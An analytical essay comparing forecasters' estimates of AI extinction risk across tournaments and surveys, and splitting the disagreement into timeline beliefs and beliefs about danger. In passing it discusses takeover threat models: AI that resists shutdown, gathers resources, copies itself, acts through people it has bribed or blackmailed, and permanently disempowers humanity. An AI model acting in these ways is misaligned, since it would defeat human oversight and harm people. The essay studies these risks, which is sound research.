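| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 | |

The first and fourth rows come from the tournament but include only participants who also answered the survey, so the extinction figures are lower than the 0.38% and 3% for all participants. The institute published the medians but not the timeline shares, which come from applying the logarithmic formula to those medians. Using 0.38% and 3% instead barely changes the shares.

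Doubt about timelines explains almost none, a fifth, or most of the superforecasters' optimism, depending on the row. A writer could accurately quote the same tournament project's 3.8% as evidence that superforecasters are timeline sceptics, or its 74.9% as evidence that they are not.

The 7% is the most robust of the three shares, even though only five domain experts answered the Bostrom question. Superforecasters gave Bostrom's verdict a probability of about 75%, so the share would have been only 13% even if the experts had been certain of it. The 63% is much less robust. It would have been 44% if the experts' median for transformative AI had been 10% instead of 15%.

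For a fourth event, the AI that passes four tests, timelines would probably also account for a very small share of the gap, 5% or less. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the domain experts' was 2046. The experts' median forecast gave it a 95% chance by 2100, and the superforecasters' reached 95% in 2120, so the two groups' probabilities for 2100 can't have been far apart.

### The deadline changes the share as well

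In the table, the deadline is 2100 for Bostrom's verdict and 2070 for the other two events. The tournament also asked about both the verdict and extinction by 2030 and 2050, so the share can be calculated for each date. These are the medians for everyone who answered.

| By | Bostrom affirms AGI: superforecasters | Bostrom affirms AGI: domain experts | AI extinction: superforecasters | AI extinction: domain experts | Timeline share |
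|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 41% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 0.03% | 1.1% | 22% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 0.38% | 3% | 7% |

Every row uses the same definition. The superforecasters' probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 was a ninth of the other group's, but their probability for 2100 was nearly as high. A forecaster can therefore doubt that AGI will arrive this decade and still expect it this century.

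Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures puts the probability of Bostrom's verdict that AGI exists by 2070 at about 42% for superforecasters and 62% for domain experts. The timeline share would then be about 18%, close to the 20% for AGI by 2070, so the difference between the first two shares in the earlier table may come mostly from their different deadlines. The definitions still greatly affect the probabilities themselves, since superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under the survey's definition. They seem to have expected Bostrom's verdict to come well before AI could replace human labour.

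### Extinction without AGI or rapid growth

The logarithmic formula assumes that AI can't cause extinction unless the defining event happens first. The survey included a direct question about the conditional risk, so this assumption can be checked.

Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% risk of extinction given AGI. Multiplied together, these come to 0.13%, which is 58% of their total risk of 0.225%. For transformative AI, 3.8% times 1% is 0.038%, or only 17% of the total. The remaining 42% of the risk lies outside the AGI event, and the remaining 83% lies outside the transformative AI event. The domain experts' answers are similar, with 60% of their 2% total risk inside the AGI event and about 22% inside the transformative AI event. So neither group treats either event, at least by 2070, as a precondition of extinction.

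Some of the risk outside the AGI event may come from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100. If superforecasters saw a further 15% chance of AGI in those thirty years, and a 0.6% risk of extinction before 2100 if it arrived then, that would account for nearly all of the missing 0.095 percentage points. Late arrival can't explain the gap for transformative AI, because the survey's question about growth above 15% already covered the years to 2100, and superforecasters gave it a 3% chance. Taken at face value, their answers place most of the extinction risk in futures where the world economy never grows that fast. This is possible, since an AI system could kill people without first speeding up economic growth.

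The 63% is therefore misleading. If the superforecasters adopted the domain experts' 15% for transformative AI and kept everything else, their risk estimate would rise only from 0.225% to about 0.32%, because most of it never depended on transformative AI. Adopting the experts' 20% for AGI would raise it to about 0.29%. With risk outside the event included, the timeline share, averaged over the two orders on the logarithmic scale, is about 10% for AGI and 9% for transformative AI. These figures count any disagreement about AGI arriving after 2070 as risk outside the event, so they may be somewhat low.

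Asked to assume AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster still gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance, half of what the median domain expert gave without that assumption. If these answers can be taken at face value, making the superforecasters certain of AGI by 2070 would close less than half of the gap between the two groups' forecasts in percentage points, and a bit over two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. But the domain experts were not certain of AGI by 2070 themselves, and gave it only a 20% chance.

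The conditional risk rose for Lena and Hugo as the event became more demanding, but it didn't for the tournament forecasters. Superforecasters gave 1% for both events, although they thought transformative AI was less than a third as likely as AGI, so they apparently didn't see explosive growth as a sign of extra danger. Domain experts gave a lower risk for transformative AI (3%) than for AGI (6%), perhaps because they thought a booming economy would mean things were going fairly well.

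The survey also asked about extinction by 2200. Given AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3%, while the domain experts' rose from 6% to 7%. The gap in conditional risk therefore shrinks from sixfold to a little over twofold. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger is disagreement about how long after AGI extinction would occur, which the timeline probability doesn't measure.

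### The same growth under two names

The survey had two questions about growth above 15%. One called such growth transformative AI and gave a deadline of 2070. The other didn't mention AI and asked whether world output would exceed 115% of its previous peak by 2100. The tournament had also included this question.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Number of domain experts | Timeline share |
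|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 15% | 23 | 63% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 (survey) | 3% | 5% | 23 | 23% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 (tournament) | 2.75% | 25% | 5 | 101% |

The second question allows thirty more years for the same outcome, so its answers should be at least as high as those to the first. Instead, the domain experts' median was a third as high, the median for experts of all kinds fell from 16% to 10%, and the superforecasters' median fell from 3.8% to 3%. Hadshar lists this among several signs that the forecasters' views "appear inconsistent".

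The label "transformative AI" is the most likely explanation for the difference. It leads people to imagine a world that AI has transformed, and they may then give the probability of that world without checking whether its economy would grow by 15% in a year. When asked only about output, they think of the history of economic growth, where nothing like this has happened. If this explanation is right, the experts' 15% probability of transformative AI is partly a forecast of something closer to AGI, to which they gave 20%.

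Taking medians can't produce this pattern by itself, because if all 23 people had given the longer deadline at least as high a probability as the shorter one, its median would have been at least as high too. But the two medians prove only that at least one of the 23 was inconsistent. The evidence for a label effect is the size of the drop and the fact that the other groups moved the same way. It would be stronger if the institute had randomly given half the respondents each wording. Fatigue or the order of the questions could also have had some effect.

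In the third row, five domain experts in the tournament gave a median of 25% on nearly the same question to which 23 in the survey gave 5%. The label can't explain this difference, because neither question used it. Teamwork and incentives might, but the more obvious explanation is the tournament group's small size, since its median is just the third-highest answer. Under one definition of transformative AI, the estimated share of the gap explained by timelines has now come out as 23%, 63% and 101%.

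Both superforecasters and experts also seemed to have shorter timelines when they rated their agreement with a statement than when they gave a probability. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%, and the two extra years can't account for these gaps.

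### How much weight can the answers bear?

The biggest doubt is whether the two questions covered the same kind of extinction. The tournament's question named AI as the cause, but the survey's conditional question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of "human extinction" assuming AGI by 2070, without saying that AI had to cause it.

The tournament also asked about extinction from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median probabilities by 2100 of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts, this time from every field. The survey's medians for extinction given AGI were the same. If respondents took the conditional question literally, they may have repeated their estimates for extinction from all causes, with the assumption of AGI making no difference.

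That reading is probably too literal, since someone who has just been told to assume AGI will naturally think about AI, and the institute labels the results as AI extinction risk. Still, the 1% might include nuclear war and pandemics, which weakens the much-quoted finding that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their estimate when they assume AGI. It doesn't weaken the conclusion that much of the risk lies in scenarios without AGI by 2070. If only part of the 1% is due to AI, then scenarios with AGI by 2070 account for even less of the superforecasters' 0.225%.

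Rounding is a related problem, because people tend to write "1%" for very small risks. If the superforecasters' true median for the total were anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, AGI by 2070 would account for between 29% and 87% of it. A comment on the institute's announcement cites a separate test in which asking members of the public for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that this would probably affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a far smaller effect would far exceed the difference between 0.225% and 1%.

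These calculations also multiply one group median by another, which can give a wrong result. Any such error would affect the risk outside the event and everything derived from it, but not the comparison between 1% given AGI and the experts' unconditional 2%.

Limited effort may also have affected the answers. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and describes the experience in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, thought that discussion hit sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks and that 59 questions spread people's attention too thinly. Another participant commented under the announcement that everything took longer than expected and that other people's notes often seemed hastily written. About 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If people were tired of the paid questions, they probably didn't give much more thought to the unpaid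 survey that followed.

Despite these problems, the survey's 78 superforecasters gave lower risks than the domain experts on every version of the question. But the data can't show with any precision how much of the gap comes from different timelines and how much from different views of the danger.

### How commentators explained the low estimates

McCluskey guessed that "something like half" of the disagreement about AI's impact came from disagreement about how powerful AI would be this century. This is in effect an estimate of how much of the dispute was about timelines, but he did not define the level of AI it refers to. In his account, many superforecasters saw recent progress as the latest round of hype in a field that had always seemed about thirty years from success. Sceptics also recalled that the internet had added less to economic growth than people predicted. Someone could accept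 this argument about growth and still expect AI to pass every test in the tournament.

McCluskey looked closely at the definitions and found none quite satisfying. He called the one based on Bostrom's verdict "pretty close to a good question", but wondered how it would resolve if an AI catastrophe killed everyone qualified to judge. He thought growth above 15% would require somewhat less than AGI. The superforecasters' medians imply the reverse, since the probability they gave such growth was less than a third of the probability they gave AGI. He would have preferred to argue about when AGI not aligned with human aims would become dangerous, and how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability.

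Karger's explanation of the groups' disagreement changes with the definition he uses. In the same interview, he stressed that the groups had similar views of AI's capabilities. Their forecasts were 2046 and 2060 for the four-test system, and 2038 and 2050 for AI having written three *New York Times* bestsellers. He thought they really disagreed about regulation and risk. But domain experts gave 15% growth a 25% chance, while superforecasters gave it 2–3%, and he said these forecasts pointed to a key mechanism behind the difference in risk. One group expected the economy to absorb new abilities quickly, and the other expected this to happen gradually and under control.

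The mechanism is plausible and resembles the step at which Lena and Hugo disagree most, but the evidence for it is thin. The 25% came from the five domain experts in the tournament, and respondents to the larger survey gave 5% against 3% on the same question.

Scott Alexander noted that the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, when GPT-4 had probably cost about $60 million already. This supports the idea that they underrated the pace of progress, but the forecast involved no definition of advanced AI, so it is little evidence about whether faster progress should have frightened them. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, its later check of the forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential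 risk.

Other explanations don't involve timelines. One commenter on the announcement suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Selection may also have affected the superforecaster group. Karger said that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who took part might have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

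Karger and colleagues suggest that both sides looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely when embarrassing feedback was further off. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. If that is the main cause, the superforecasters' 13% for AGI and 1% for extinction given AGI may both come from a general doubt about dramatic claims, and treating them as separate judgments about timelines and danger would miss their shared source.

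## Do AI risk sceptics expect advanced AI later, or expect it to be safer?

Sceptics expect both, and how much of each depends on how advanced AI is defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, sceptics and worried participants gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but their forecasts of when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world differed by four centuries.

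The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them through a wide search that began with recommendations from its funder, Open Philanthropy.

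Participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. But the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 only rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's only fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave policy responses to AI as the reason.

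The final medians differ by a factor of about 167. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so this gap doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general. The study is useful here because the same 22 people answered questions about several versions of advanced AI.

| Event | Sceptics | Concerned | Timeline share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% | About 0% |
| Growth above 15% by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 60% by the formula |
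| AI displaces humans as the main force | Median year 2450 | Median year 2045 | Unknown, as nobody gave a probability |

The figures for powerful AI come from a survey in which participants divided their probability among eleven possible futures. Powerful AI would count as developed if more than 60% of a panel of economists agreed that it existed. One of the futures was that nobody develops it by 2100, to which the median sceptic gave 10% and the median concerned participant 12%. Under this definition, then, the sceptics were no more doubtful than the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. Dividing each group's risk forecast by its probability that powerful AI is developed by 2100 gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, so the gap between their risk forecasts appears to come entirely from how dangerous they expect powerful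 AI to be.

### Why the 60% for economic growth is wrong

The formula gives 60% for growth because the concerned group thought it 21.5 times as likely as the sceptics did. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15%, higher than the highest sceptical forecast of about 11%.

If this difference explained 60% of the gap, sceptics who accepted a 43% chance of such growth should raise their risk estimate from 0.12% to about 2.6%. Their answers imply a much smaller rise. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.5% if the growth happened and 0.1% if it didn't. Those answers give a total risk of about 0.11% with a 2% chance of growth and about 0.27% with a 43% chance.

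The formula fails because it assumes that AI can't cause a catastrophe without the growth. The median concerned participant put the risk at 26% with the growth and almost 20% without it. Once that second risk is included and the share is averaged over the two orders on the logarithmic scale, timelines account for about 10% of the gap. This figure is rough because it combines group medians, but it is close to the 9% from the earlier tournament's survey.

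The participants disagreed about whether growth above 15% would raise the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four thought it would make no difference. In the concerned group, six expected lower risk and five expected higher risk. Among the sceptics, five expected higher risk, two expected lower risk and four expected no difference.

Two concerned participants, whom the institute calls Vincent and Stella, show how this can happen. Vincent put the risk at 60% if the growth happened and about 14% if it didn't, because AI useful enough to transform the economy probably has a lot in common with AI that could destroy us. Stella put it at 1% if the growth happened and about 20% if it didn't. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took a yes to mean that people had built extremely capable AI and managed to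 control it. Another concerned participant pointed out that humanity would have to survive the year of growth for it to count.

A higher probability of growth therefore gives Vincent reason to worry more and Stella reason to worry less. The formula treats it in both cases as a shorter timeline that raises risk. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant would be expected to change if they learned the answer to each question. Learning the answer to the growth question would be expected to increase the typical pair's disagreement.

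### What happens between powerful AI and displacement?

The sceptics' median year for displacement is 2450, although they gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. Three answered "never" and one didn't answer, so 2450 is better read as "centuries away" than as a precise date. The Forecasting Research Institute looked into the reasons for the long gap between powerful AI and displacement by reading participants' explanations and holding three follow-up calls. It regards the results as preliminary, and its summary of the study lists the gap among the questions that need more research.

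One reason is that AI can meet the definition of powerful AI, exceeding people in 95% of cognitive domains, while a long tail of important tasks still requires human work. The sceptics compared this with self-driving cars, which could handle most driving long before they could handle all of it.

The sceptics also expected physical abilities to lag behind mental ones, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. An AI would need physical abilities to gain control of physical resources. One sceptic, Ash, cited long experience of how hard it is to keep machines running. Some thought AI would run out of useful training data. Two said they would change their views if AI could learn from sensory data as people do, because they expected only limited gains from reading more text.

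Finally, people might not use powerful AI widely, because it costs too much or because governments decide against it. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The concerned group replied that the interval could be very short. AI that matched human researchers would speed up AI research because it could work faster and more cheaply, and existing methods might be enough to build such an AI. It might not need robots to act in the world. One concerned participant, Quentin, suggested that it could act through computer systems, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed. But Quentin thought the sceptics' most helpful point was how long it might take to integrate AI into the economy.

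The reply about robots is strong against the claim that AI can't be dangerous without a body, but weaker against a date of 2450, because displacing humans as the main force in the world takes much more than causing a disaster. Still, slow robotics and cautious companies aren't enough to explain an interval of more than three centuries. The sceptics would also have to explain why AI systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work wouldn't help to solve those problems within a few decades. Some of them expected AI to remain a tool under human direction, which explains such a long interval better than any technical delay.

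### The same belief under two names

Suppose a sceptic expects powerful AI in 2060, but expects people to remain in charge of it until 2450. If the forecast event is powerful AI, the expectation of long human control is a reason to give a low conditional risk, and the sceptic seems to think advanced AI is safe. If the forecast event is displacement, the same expectation is a reason to give a low probability of it happening by an earlier date, and the sceptic seems to think advanced AI is a long way off.

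The table shows how much difference this could make. The first row uses the groups' medians. The second subtracts the chance that powerful AI exists but isn't widely used. The third uses invented probabilities of displacement by 2100, 3% for the sceptics and 80% for the concerned group, because participants in the study gave only a year.

| Event by 2100 | Sceptics' timeline probability | Sceptics' conditional risk | Concerned timeline probability | Concerned conditional risk | Timeline share |
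|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | 90% | 0.13% | 88% | 23% | About 0% |
| Powerful AI in wide use | 70% | 0.17% | 84% | 24% | 4% |
| AI displaces humans (invented) | 3% | 4% | 80% | 25% | 64% |

Limited use of AI therefore explains very little of the gap, even though it was one of the sceptics' reasons. Most of the change comes between wide use and displacement. The 64% is sensitive to the invented figures. It would be 41% if the sceptics gave displacement a 10% chance, and 86% if they gave it a 1% chance.

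It would also be too high if AI could cause a catastrophe without displacing humans first, which the sceptics seem to have believed. They gave medians of 0.03% for people deliberately using AI to cause extinction by 2100, 0.02% for AI causing it intentionally, and 0.01% for AI causing it by accident. Deliberate misuse makes up about half of the total, and a person with a powerful enough weapon could cause extinction without AI being in charge of the world.

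Some of the sceptics explained their position in terms of time. James, for example, would have taken a very different view of the danger over the three centuries after this one. When the institute asked what would reassure the sceptics, one answer was AI investment falling by 2030 to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, which would halve their median estimate of the risk to 0.05%. Slower progress would be reassuring if the danger comes from AI that arrives later than powerful AI but might still arrive this century.

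Other arguments were about safety and would apply under almost any definition of advanced AI. The sceptics thought that an advanced AI could have an enormous range of goals, few of which would involve killing everyone. Gus suggested that it might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. The concerned group answered that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The sceptics accepted that this could happen, but wanted to see it in real systems before treating it as likely. They added that deception and violence take a lot of effort, so an AI might find easier ways to achieve its goals.

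The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be very hard. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. The ratio of 32 is much smaller than the ratio of 167 for existential catastrophe, so part of the original gap reflects disagreement about whether anyone would survive. But most of the gap remains when measured on a logarithmic scale.

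The sceptics expected AI to change the world less, for better or worse, than the concerned group did, so "safer" is a slightly misleading word for their view. The survey asked about a future in which people use powerful AI and life is excellent, with median well-being above 8 out of 10. The concerned group gave this 38%, and the sceptics 13.5%. The sceptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group did to middling well-being, to powerful AI that hardly anyone uses, and even to AI making life miserable without killing most people. This fits the broader difference in outlook that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, in which the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption would make both displacement and sudden extinction seem unlikely this century.

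### Would rapid progress worry the sceptics?

If the sceptics already expected powerful AI, impressive new abilities shouldn't alarm them much. The study provides a way to test this, because participants estimated the risk by 2100 assuming that various events would happen by 2030. These are the sceptics' median estimates.

| Event by 2030 | Probability | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
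| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| A robot builds a detailed model car from instructions | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| AI causes two large disasters, the second worse than the first | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

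The first three events concern what AI can do and would barely change the estimates. Each of the last two, in which AI does dangerous things or has the means to escape control, would raise the median at least tenfold.

The mathematics question was whether an AI system would supply the key pieces of a solution to a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. This has probably already happened. The machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI systems helped to produce in November 2026, as VentureBeat reported, seems to qualify, though a panel would have to judge how much the AI contributed. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance, and the concerned group 10%. By the sceptics' own account, such a proof should barely change their view of the risk.

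These answers have weaknesses. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on most of them, including the first three in the table, and people may be poor at predicting how they will change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three lowered their estimates during the study because of policy responses. Sceptics may also react more strongly to seeing AI do most office work than they expected when they imagined it in 2023.

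Even so, nothing due by 2030 seemed likely to settle the argument. The question about whether AI could copy itself and evade shutdown was expected to narrow the typical pair's disagreement more than any other, but only by about 5%. Most of that would come from the concerned participant becoming slightly less worried if evaluators found no such ability.

### Risk over a thousand years

The two groups seem much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the other group 40%, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours reported this as sceptics seeing a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes", which suggests that the two groups agreed about the danger and disagreed mainly about when it would come.

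| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to about 40%, not 30%, because they are separate medians. The two groups' figures still show that the concerned group expects most of the danger this century and the sceptics expect most of it afterwards.

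But the thousand-year question changed the outcome as well as the deadline. Besides extinction, it counted AI halving the human population or reducing well-being in the median country to below 4 out of 10. The median country scored about 5.7 in the years before the study. With the deadline still at 2100, broadening the outcome reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts from 167 to less than 5. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the apparent agreement comes from counting more kinds of disaster, and the rest from allowing more time.

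The groups also seem to have had different disasters in mind. If each group's median forecasts for the separate outcomes by 2100 are added up, extinction makes up about two thirds of the total for the concerned group and less than 1% for the sceptics, who were mainly worried about very low well-being. The study didn't ask about extinction alone over a thousand years, so it can't show whether the sceptics thought extinction was far off or unlikely at any date.

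### Less than 1% by 2043

A well-known argument for long timelines is about a much stricter event. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) put the chance at 0.4%. They wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy's essay contest, which defined AGI as, roughly, AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stress that this is a much higher bar than huge progress in AI, since even a superhuman system wouldn't meet it if it cost more than human workers.

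The 0.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each of which assumes the earlier ones. The three most contested steps are:

- a 60% chance that researchers find suitable algorithms in time;
- a 40% chance that AI can then learn quickly enough from trial and error;
- a 16% chance that it can then do the work for $25 an hour or less.

Together these give just under 4%, and the other seven steps reduce it by another factor of about ten.

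In a comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a reader objected that the argument required too many separate successes, since very good algorithms, for example, could make up for expensive computers. The reader compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above average. For bell-shaped quantities, that gives about 3% when the right answer is 50%. A co-author replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, so each estimate assumes success at the earlier steps.

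The reply is correct as a point about probability, provided that every step is necessary. But it is hard for a forecaster to allow fully for the earlier steps in ten estimates in a row, and if each estimate is a little too low, the product will be far too low. Raising all ten by a fifth would make the result about six times as large.

The reader also argued that AI could learn physical skills quickly by running thousands of copies at once. The author replied that real-world practice is slow and expensive, as the makers of self-driving cars had found, and questioned how an AI could become the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children. In another exchange about whether AI might speed up building chip factories and power plants, the authors' side said that the estimates allowed for help from earlier AI, but not from the AGI that those factories would be needed to train.

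The swimming instructor example shows how strictly the event is defined and why the 0.4% is a poor guide to risk. An AI that could design a pathogen or break into a power grid would be dangerous even if it couldn't teach a child to swim. The author and the reader both expected highly capable but uneven AI to come first. The event would not include any catastrophe that such AI caused.

Rosenberg and colleagues thank Sanders for comments on their report, but they keep the participants anonymous, so the acknowledgement doesn't show that he was one of the eleven sceptics. Even if he was, the paper's 0.4% couldn't replace the group's timeline probability, because it is for a different event and a deadline 57 years earlier. Dividing the sceptics' 0.12% risk by 0.4% would give a conditional risk of 30%, higher than the concerned group's 23% for powerful AI.

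## Why did one panel give 80% to APS systems and 40% to AGI by 2070?

The panel consisted of superforecasters whom Good Judgment asked to review Carlsmith's argument in 2022 and 2023. Their two figures are for different events, and AGI in the panel's sense is the harder one to bring about. That explains why the AGI figure is lower, but it is less clear why it is only half the APS figure. The panel looks less sceptical about timelines than Carlsmith if the 80% figure is compared with his, and more sceptical if the 40% figure is used.

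### Carlsmith's six premises

These are the six linked premises of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, all with a deadline of 2070, and Carlsmith's original probabilities:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
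4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives 5.1%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Low guesses for every premise gave a total of about 0.1%, and high guesses gave about 40%.

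His May 2022 note raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. Faster timelines can't account for the whole rise. With the other five premises unchanged, even certainty that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 would bring the total only to 7.9%, so he must also have become more worried about what happens once such systems are feasible, or about catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

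The 65% came mainly from Carlsmith's own view of AI progress, but he also cited other people's forecasts, and none of them was about APS systems:

- Cotra's model gave more than 65% to transformative AI by 2070.
- Metaculus users gave 54% to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, and their median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038.
- AI researchers, in the survey published in 2017, gave more than 30% or more than 50% to HLMI by 2066, depending on the form of the question.
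- The same researchers gave 3% or 10% to full automation of labour by 2066.

A forecast for HLMI can still inform one for APS systems. APS systems have a lower capability threshold, so someone who gives HLMI an even chance has good reason to give APS systems at least that much. The 3% for full automation is almost no evidence against the 65% for APS systems, because AI could be dangerous long before it can do every job. Carlsmith himself called the researchers' views inconsistent and advised against giving the numbers much weight.

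He also told readers who prefer a different milestone to use it in the first premise. They would then have to re-estimate the other five premises. A reader who entered the 10% for full automation and left the rest unchanged would get a total of 0.8%, which combines the timeline of one event with the dangers of another.

### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for the review. The FTX Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

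In September 2022, 21 superforecasters read the report and gave their probabilities separately. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then moved the questions to a platform where forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts as of May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Panel, September 2022 | Panel, May 2023 | Part of the gap |
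|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | −6% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | −4% |
| 3. Alignment difficult | 40% | 50% | 58% | −12% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 65% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 27% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | |
| Panel's own total | | 0.3% | 1% | |

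The last column shows each premise's share of the gap between the two products, 5.1% and 0.2%, on a logarithmic scale. The panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises, and more so in May than in September. Its optimism comes from the last three, especially the 5% chance it gave that AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity.

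More than a quarter of the gap comes from the sixth premise, that a world in which people have permanently lost power to AI systems is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely an ethical question, so he says he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. A superforecaster could agree with him about everything that will happen by 2070 and still give a risk estimate less than half of his, because they disagree about what makes a future bad.

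Good Judgment also asked about its own $25-an-hour version of AGI. The panel gave it a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the panel gave a 6% chance that loss of control over AGI would end humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200.

Multiplying the panel's 80% for APS systems by its 6% for catastrophe does not give an estimate comparable to Carlsmith's 5%, because the 6% assumes AGI instead of APS systems and allows 130 more years for the catastrophe. The product, 4.8%, is close to 5%, but that does not show that the forecasts agree. Comparing them requires restating the answers so that they concern the same event.

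### Can 80% and 40% both be right?

In a footnote to *Superforecasting the premises*, Carlsmith says that the two figures are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but that it is "a further question" whether the differences justify such a large gap.

The APS definition is in some ways less demanding than the AGI one, even though it requires planning and strategic awareness. APS systems don't have to do every job, and they only have to be feasible, whereas AGI has to exist and meet the price limit.

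Suppose AGI in this sense can't exist unless APS systems are feasible. The panel's figures then imply that, if APS systems are feasible by 2070, there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist by then. AGI could easily take longer. For example, APS systems might become feasible only in 2065, leaving five years to make them cheap and to build good robots, or governments might forbid companies from building them.

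However, the panel gave AGI only 60% by 2100, still below the 80% it gave APS systems by 2070, so a short delay between the two doesn't explain the figures. The forecasters must have expected a very long delay, or thought that machines might never do every job at that price.

Such a long interval is surprising under the strongest reading of the APS definition, in which the systems nearly fully automate scientific research and engineering and do both better than any human. Machines like that should be good at designing robots and cheaper computer chips. The concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration made much the same argument to the sceptics. The most likely explanation is that many of the superforecasters had weaker systems in mind for the first premise, which the deliberately low capability threshold allows.

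The two medians may also come from partly different people, because forecasters joined the project after the first round. The published individual answers cover only the six premises, so readers can't tell from them how many forecasters gave about 80% to APS systems and 40% to AGI.

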